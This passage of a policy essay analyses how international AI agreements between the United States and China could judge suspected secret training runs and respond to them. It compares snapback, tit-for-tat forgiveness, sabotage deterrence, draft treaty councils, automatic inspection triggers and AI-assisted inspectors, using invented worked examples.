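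In 2025, snapback restored the sanctions in law on schedule, 30 days after the complaint. But each country has to apply UN sanctions through its own officials and ports, and Russia and China said they would not recognise the restored sanctions. A procedure that prevents a veto in the Security Council therefore does not guarantee that countries will comply.

An AI agreement could use the same idea on a smaller scale. Suppose A sells B a monthly quota of chips in return for B's declarations. B could block any response if the sales continued until both agreed to stop them, so the agreement could instead end them 30 days after a complaint unless both agreed to continue. A might then complain on weak evidence whenever it wanted to stop selling, so the agreement should make A lose something too, such as access to B's data centres.

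The United States and China accepted snapback against Iran. It is much less likely that either would accept it against itself.

### Retaliating after a mistake

An automatic response is dangerous when accusations can be wrong. Game theorists study this danger with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's points first.

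| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, each player does better by defecting. Over many rounds, cooperation can last if each fears the other's reaction. A player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two such players who never make mistakes each earn 3 points a round.

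Now suppose B defects once by accident. In the next round A copies the defection, while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves both defecting. Over a very long game, the four combinations in the table become equally common, so each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 2.25. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise this long-run average, because feuds then start less often but last longer.

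The players can recover most of the loss by forgiving a third of apparent defections. The average rises to about 2.97 if each player makes a mistake in one move in a hundred, and is still about 2.86 if each makes a mistake in one move in twenty.

With these payoffs, players can safely forgive at most a third of defections. A player who defects deliberately gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 points in the next round (0 instead of 3) if the other player retaliates. When retaliation follows two times out of three, the expected loss is 2 points, which cancels the gain. More forgiveness would make occasional cheating profitable.

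Forgiveness doesn't have to be random in practice. A could overlook a late declaration but respond to a second one within a year, or respond to a small breach by doing less harm than it suffered. The aim is to keep one mistake from setting off an endless series of equal replies.

Another remedy is contrition, in which a player who has defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back, and both then return to cooperation. Each player scores 5 points over the two rounds, only one fewer than without the mistake. The Soviets did something similar in 1976, when they held back new submarines after falling behind on dismantling launchers.

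But contrition fails if the players disagree about who made the mistake. Suppose B cooperates, but A's satellites wrongly indicate that it defected. A retaliates and expects B to accept it. B sees this as an unprovoked defection, so it retaliates and expects A to accept that. Both are following the rule honestly, yet they take turns defecting as they would under tit for tat. Similarly, Russia and the United States each described their own conduct over New START as a response to the other's.

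Outside inspectors could be useful even without the power to punish, because if both governments accept a finding about what happened, they know which of them should show contrition. Forgiveness doesn't require such a finding, so it is the better remedy when the governments have no source of facts they both trust.

### When one breach may be enough

In the repeated game, there is always another round in which to retaliate. That assumption fits trade disputes and most missile limits, but it may not fit advanced AI if a single secret training run could give a country a lead that its rival never closed.

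Suppose the payoffs are the same, but each round is worth 90% of the one before. Permanent cooperation is then worth 30 points to B. If B defects and A responds by defecting forever, B gets 5 points once and 1 in every later round, worth 14 in total, which is less than half as much. But the secret model might give B a permanent advantage, so that it collects 5 points in every round, worth 50 in total. If the chance of that exceeds 44%, B should cheat, however firmly A has promised to retaliate.

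Nobody knows whether any training run would have this effect. Leads in AI have been short so far because competitors copy methods quickly. But a government that merely believes in a decisive lead may act as if one existed. A would be unwise to forgive a third of such breaches. It can be lenient about small or declared runs, but should save its fastest response for large secret ones, which it would need to act on while they were still under way.

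### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that states can deter each other from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

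Sabotage could start secretly, with spies or insiders degrading a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to bombing the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat is credible because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. Unlike a court case, sabotage could stop a training run before it finished.

The main objection is that the same state makes the accusation, judges it and uses force. In the earlier example with invented figures, a single alarm about B's building meant a 32% chance of a secret run. If A sabotaged every building that set off such an alarm, about two-thirds of them would have no secret run. B could not contest the evidence before the attack, and it might reasonably see sabotage of a lawful data centre as the start of a war. The trigger for sabotage is also vaguer than a limit of 10^25 operations,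 because states may disagree about which projects amount to a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that they are largely describing an existing situation. They argue that a state that feared a rival's AI project would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed a doctrine, so it is better to make the threat predictable. They recommend that governments build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and explain in advance how they would escalate. They also suggest inspections, partly carried out by AI, to distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones without exposing secrets.

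This is a good answer to the complaint that they are inventing a new danger, and their precautions would probably prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't give the accused state a way to challenge the verdict. If inspections were reliable enough to provide one, the two governments would already have much of what they need for an agreement and could try milder responses first.

Sabotage by A would be hard to justify as a countermeasure. Bombing the building would be a use of force, which Article 50 rules out. A cyberattack that stopped the chips for a week without damaging them would be easier to defend, though governments disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. Either way, A would be legally responsible for the attack if B turned out to be innocent.

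Sabotage may also come too late or hit the wrong target. If B finishes the model and copies it to other sites, destroying the original chips achieves little. A also has to know where the run is taking place, and the threat is weakest against small or scattered sites that satellites can't find. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also provides for "protective actions", but within an agreement with rules and institutions.

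## Who would judge under the proposed AI agreements

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create two bodies. An Executive Council would rule on suspected breaches. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, the two governments most likely to accuse each other. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training runs and coordinate inspections, under a Director-General whom the council appoints for four years.

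### From a complaint to a ruling

Suppose A and B are the two council members, and A suspects a secret training run in B's building. A must notify B, the Director-General and the council. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state up to ten days to answer such a complaint. Scher and colleagues cut this to five days because AI changes so quickly, and think even that may be too long.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
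|---|---|---|
| B acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | B |
| B explains itself | 5 days | B |
| The council orders a challenge inspection | None | A and B together |
| B opens the site | 24 hours after the order | B must comply |
| The council rules on the breach | None | A and B together |

The council decides by consensus, and nothing in the articles on the council, inspections or disputes makes an accused member step aside. B therefore votes on whether inspectors may enter its building and on whether it broke the treaty. (The consensus rule applies to "proactive" decisions. The draft doesn't define the word, but a ruling against a member presumably counts.)

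Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections in their draft AI agreement on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the council on the IAEA's board. They changed the voting so that either of the council's two members can stop both the inspection and the ruling, whereas no single member can block a case under the Convention or on the IAEA's board.

B could also object to the inspectors, since the accuser and the accused must both approve the team. The Technical Body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent most disputes over who serves on it. During the 24 hours before B has to open the site, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it. They could stop B from driving chips away, but not from erasing records. Each country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year.

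If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. These powers are more useful against other countries than against A or B. If the suspicious building were in a third country, C, then C would have no vote, and A and B could send inspectors within a day of agreeing to. But either A or B could protect C by refusing to agree.

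The draft thus gives two governments joint authority over everyone else and leaves them to judge each other. Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects who has power over AI and can change rules quickly. They are probably right that neither the United States nor China would let other countries outvote it. Governments in C's position may find this defense less convincing, because the council could invite them to its debates and show them sensitive information but would not have to give them a vote.

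The paper also outlines six stages by which the world might reach such a treaty. At the second stage, the United States and China would give each other advance notice of large training runs, much as A and B have agreed to do. The council would begin work only at the fourth stage, so until then nobody would judge whether the two governments had kept their promises.

### Informants and intelligence

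The Technical Body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. This would let each country's intelligence service check the evidence and would prevent international officials from withholding an awkward report.

It would also expose informants. If an engineer in B told the Technical Body about the secret run, the body would have to forward the report to B's government. Another clause requires the body to protect informants' identities, but the draft doesn't explain how it could do that while withholding nothing. Removing the engineer's name may not help if only a few people knew about the run. Evidence from A could reveal A's secrets to B in the same way, so A would probably withhold its best evidence from the body responsible for investigating.

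*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same text but handles declared training runs differently. Its international agency would keep information about these runs to itself unless it found that one violated the treaty. It would then give all the parties enough information to decide whether the run complied. International officials would judge before governments did, so they could miss a violation that a national intelligence service would have recognised. But a government would have less reason to fear that declaring a run would reveal its methods to a rival.

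### A council of fifteen

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also has a larger council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other parties would elect ten more members for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. A majority could order a challenge inspection or rule on a violation.

B would still vote on its own case, but it would need other members' votes to win. If all 15 members voted, A would need eight votes. But the quorum is ten, and the draft doesn't say whether an inspection needs a majority of all members or only of those voting. If only ten attended and all of them voted, A would need eight votes under the first rule and six under the second. Negotiators should settle this before signing, because an accused government would raise it afterwards.

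A council of fifteen is much more likely than a council of two to reach a verdict against a great power, so a great power is less likely to sign a treaty that sets up the larger council.

### Force before a verdict

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a party act without a ruling. Any party could take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that a state is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a party would need credible evidence only of the run.

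Under the article, a state should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. It must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The state may not use the action to take territory or change a government. In return, the other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules.

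The council would review each action afterwards and could penalise the state responsible if it found the action unnecessary or badly aimed. But A would vote on the review of its own attack, so if A bombed a cryptocurrency mine by mistake, B could not get a ruling against A without A's consent. A could also decide for itself when the threat had ended. The draft doesn't specify how probable a breach must be before the evidence counts as credible, so A could act on a single alarm.

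Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security, so it is better to say openly when force is acceptable. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. But those deadlines apply only to the accused state's answer to a complaint, and the council has none for its ruling. A government that feared a rival would finish a model within weeks would have little reason to wait for a council in which that rival had a veto.

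The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Countries that sign the treaty arguably accept the risk of Protective Actions, but the draft also allows them against countries that never sign.

### Who wins a deadlock

A consensus rule favours the side that benefits if no decision is made. In a dispute over a hidden building, that side is the accused, because inspectors cannot enter without agreement.

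For declared training runs, the draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite effect. Any run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, so either can stop it from beginning. B therefore has a reason to hide its runs, because A can block any run B declares but can't inspect a hidden one without B's consent. The draft could remove this incentive by letting an inspection go ahead unless both council members voted against it. The limit of 20 a year would keep A from abusing the right.

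Chips could also stop working automatically when the parties deadlock. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work only with a valid licence. Several parties could each hold part of the key that issues licences, so that no party could issue one alone. If every key holder had to agree, A could refuse to sign new licences, and B's chips would stop when their current ones ran out. A could do this without going through a council where B could veto the response.

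A power like that would be dangerous if the accuser were wrong or dishonest. A could shut down B's hospitals along with its secret training run. B could do the same to A, and Harack and colleagues compare this mutual vulnerability to nuclear deterrence. They also suggest looking at voting rules that don't give every key holder a veto. Chips already in use would need locks added to their racks or enclosures. Those locks might be easy to remove, so B could run its hidden building on old hardware.

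### Proposals that stop at the evidence

Other AI proposals cover the gathering of evidence in much more detail than who rules on it. Miotti's proposed treaty of 2023 leaves disputes to negotiation "or by other peaceful means of the parties' choice". The parties would have to report suspected dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. They would also promise to negotiate the creation of an enforcement agency, but until those negotiations succeeded, each party would judge the others for itself.

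*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement almost identical to the one between A and B. The United States and China would have to declare large training runs in advance, and companies would keep records that nobody could alter without detection. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with lists of chips and request managed access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on the consequences of a serious breach, which could include more inspections or loss of access to each other's markets.

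Daley doesn't specify how the two governments would run the secretariat if they disagreed. He acknowledges that even a very good technical protocol can't determine who should rule on ambiguous evidence. That gap matters because he expects a cycle in which B fears spying and restricts what A can see. This leaves A uncertain, and opponents of the agreement within A cite the uncertainty to demand a stricter standard of proof. That requires more access, which makes B more afraid of spying.

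Someone has to be able to end that cycle by ruling that the evidence is good enough. Daley proposes a panel that both sides trust, with security clearances where necessary, to test claims about how a country might cheat. The panel would work from scenarios agreed in advance, disclose its funding, have others repeat its tests and publish how uncertain its results were. It would test the monitoring system rather than judge individual cases. But if it had already found that the system mistakes one cryptocurrency mine in fifty for a data centre, A and B would have less to argue about when the system raised an alarm.

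They would have to start well before any dispute. Daley notes that the scientists who developed concepts for monitoring the nuclear test ban worked together for two decades, and he thinks an AI agreement can't wait that long. He also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to accept his proposal.

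In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues). The paper examines how broad goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" and describes ways of checking them based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also discusses how the United States and China could develop verification methods that both trust. Checkable claims would help inspectors make findings, but someone would still have to decide whether a country had breached the agreement and choose a response.

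### Who sets an automatic trigger

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies in computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, without a government having to request it, because states are reluctant to accuse countries with powerful allies. Their proposed inspectorate would monitor data from power grids, chip exports and cloud computing services, along with measurements that companies volunteered. It could also inspect at a state's request and make routine visits to the largest sites.

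They leave the trigger's settings for later work. An invented example shows how much these settings matter. Suppose the inspectorate receives electricity data for 1,000 lawful sites and calculates how many megawatts each owner has failed to explain. The true figure for each site is zero, but measurement errors scatter the results around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. B's hidden cluster uses 14 unexplained megawatts, measured with the same error.

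| Unexplained load that triggers an inspection | Lawful sites inspected, out of 1,000 | Chance of inspecting B's building |
|---|---|---|
| 5 megawatts | 159 | 96% |
| 10 megawatts | 23 | 79% |
| 15 megawatts | 1 | 42% |

A would probably argue for a trigger of 5 megawatts and B for 15, because they disagree about whether a missed cluster or a false alarm is worse. A human judge has to weigh those two errors in each case. Negotiators who set a trigger weigh them once, before anyone knows which building will be under suspicion, which should make it easier to be fair.

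The negotiators also have to decide whether to publish the setting. If B knows that inspections start at 10 megawatts, it can split its cluster between two buildings that use 7 megawatts each. If the setting is secret, B can't tell whether the inspectorate changed it to catch B. The inspectorate could write the setting down with a long random number and give both governments a cryptographic fingerprint of the two together. It could later reveal the setting and the number to prove that the setting hadn't changed.

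### Who reads the result

Someone also has to decide what the data mean before the trigger can work. If the owner of B's building says it is a cryptocurrency mine, an official must either accept the explanation, which reduces the unexplained load to zero, or reject it and let the inspection go ahead. This is much the same judgement that A's analysts would have made. The electricity data also come from companies in B, which could report a false figure or none.

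The simplest triggers avoid some of these problems because they apply regardless of why something happened. Harack and colleagues consider sealed shipping containers of AI chips that a military could keep in secret locations. If a container lost contact for more than "X seconds", its owner would have to bring it in for another inspection. Nobody would need to establish whether the owner had cut the connection deliberately. The negotiators would still have to choose X, and a low number would mean recalling containers after brief network faults.

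If the alert goes only to the head of the inspectorate, a powerful government can press that person to ignore it. For records of network traffic, Harack and colleagues suggest that A, B and a neutral party each supply a monitoring system, and that all three be alerted automatically if the systems' results don't match. This makes the alert hard to suppress but warns B that inspectors may be coming.

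An automatic trigger can require an inspection, but it can't make a party admit the inspectors. If the party refuses, someone has to decide whether the refusal is itself a breach. Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't name a body to decide that or to judge what the inspectors find.

### AI systems and people as inspectors

Software could check compliance as well as raise alarms. One scheme in the report by Harack and colleagues relies on cryptographic fingerprints of a data centre's work, as do the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose. Software in a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected would compare B's data with the fingerprints and test whether the work had followed the rules. The software could include AI systems that read text or watch video. A would learn the result but never see the data.

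The two governments can erase an AI inspector's memory when it has finished, which is an important advantage over a human inspector. But whoever writes its tests influences the verdict, and a test could contain hidden code for spying. Harack and colleagues propose that each side review the other's code before it runs. They also want researchers to develop ways to show that a secret test measures what its owner claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

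The scheme works only for rules that a computer can check. It can't by itself verify work in which an AI system used the internet, because the system could send or receive data outside the monitored area. It also wouldn't help with B's hidden building, which would produce no fingerprints until somebody found it.

Harack and colleagues therefore consider adding human assessors, who could step in when a test flagged a problem or A challenged its result. The assessors would work inside the neutral data centre and see only the material that B had agreed to show them. For each question, an assessor could send out only a yes or a no, perhaps using flags visible from outside the building.

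A yes-or-no answer protects B's secrets but tells A little about how serious the breach was, and A's response should depend on that. A could instead ask several questions, such as whether the run exceeded 10^25 operations, twice that or ten times that. Because the answers would come without reasons, B could not challenge the reasoning on appeal, so it should be able to demand a fresh assessment by different people. Harack and colleagues suggest having neutral data centres in several countries, which would make that possible.

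Assessors cannot unlearn what they have seen, so they might have to promise not to work for any government or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases, they might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations, but that a few people might accept it to save an important treaty. The offer would be more believable if the treaty named the volunteers and specified their pay before a dispute began.

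Using AI to analyse evidence can also make a government less willing to provide any. Daley points out that a system good enough to detect a forbidden run may also infer from harmless-looking records how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. B must also consider what better systems might extract from the same records in five years. It might therefore be more willing to accept a weaker system that deletes its data than a stronger one that keeps everything.

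### The same case under four designs

These proposals suggest four basic designs for judging breaches. Each party could judge alone. A two-member council could decide by consensus. An independent inspectorate could make findings and let the parties decide how to respond. Or an anomaly could trigger an inspection without an accusation, and the parties would again decide how to respond.

To compare them, suppose B's building holds 10,000 H100s instead of 7,000, so a run of 10^25 operations takes 29 days. The following timings are invented. A's satellites raise an alarm on day 5. Each decision by a government, the council or the inspectorate takes three days. B opens its building within one day, and the inspection takes four days. Under the council, B also has its five days to explain itself. The automatic trigger needs seven days of electricity data.

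| Design | Who can block it | Evidence to share | Earliest response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party judges alone | Nobody | None | Day 8 | A acts against an innocent B and may itself break the agreement |
| Two-member council | A or B, at each vote | A must convince B's own government | Day 21, if B agrees | One inspection |
| Independent findings | B can refuse entry but can't stop a report | A shows its evidence to the inspectors, and B shows them the building | Day 16 | One inspection, with a finding that clears B |
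| Automatic trigger | B can refuse entry or withhold data | B's electricity and chip records, continuously | Day 15 | One inspection for each false trigger, or 23 at the 10-megawatt setting |

At the rental price used earlier, switching off the chips for a four-day inspection would cost B about $2 million. Under self-judgement, a false alarm could do far more damage, because A might act on that alarm alone.

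Day 21 is an optimistic estimate for the council, because a guilty B would refuse the inspection. A would learn of the refusal by day 13 and could decide on its own response by day 16, eight days later than if it had never asked for an inspection. If B is innocent, those days aren't wasted, because B would have a good reason to let the inspectors in. But a refusal would not prove B guilty, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors showed.

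The independent inspectorate would also report a refusal by day 9, so A could respond by day 12. The refusal, unlike a veto in a private council, would come with a public account of what the inspectors had wanted to see and why. Other governments could use this account to decide whether to join A's response.

The results depend heavily on when A notices the building. From A's first alarm, self-judgement takes three days, independent findings take 11 and the council takes 16. To respond before the run ends, A would have to notice the building by day 26 under self-judgement, day 18 with independent findings or day 13 with the council. If the chips were twice as fast, the run would last only 14 and a half days. Independent findings would then come in time only if A noticed by day 3, and the council would always be too late.

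The automatic trigger saves only one day compared with an inspectorate that waits for A's tip. It is more useful when A gives no tip, either because its satellites missed the building or because its government did not want to upset B before a summit. The trigger could then still send inspectors on day 7. If the chips were twice as fast, though, even this response would come half a day after B had finished the model.
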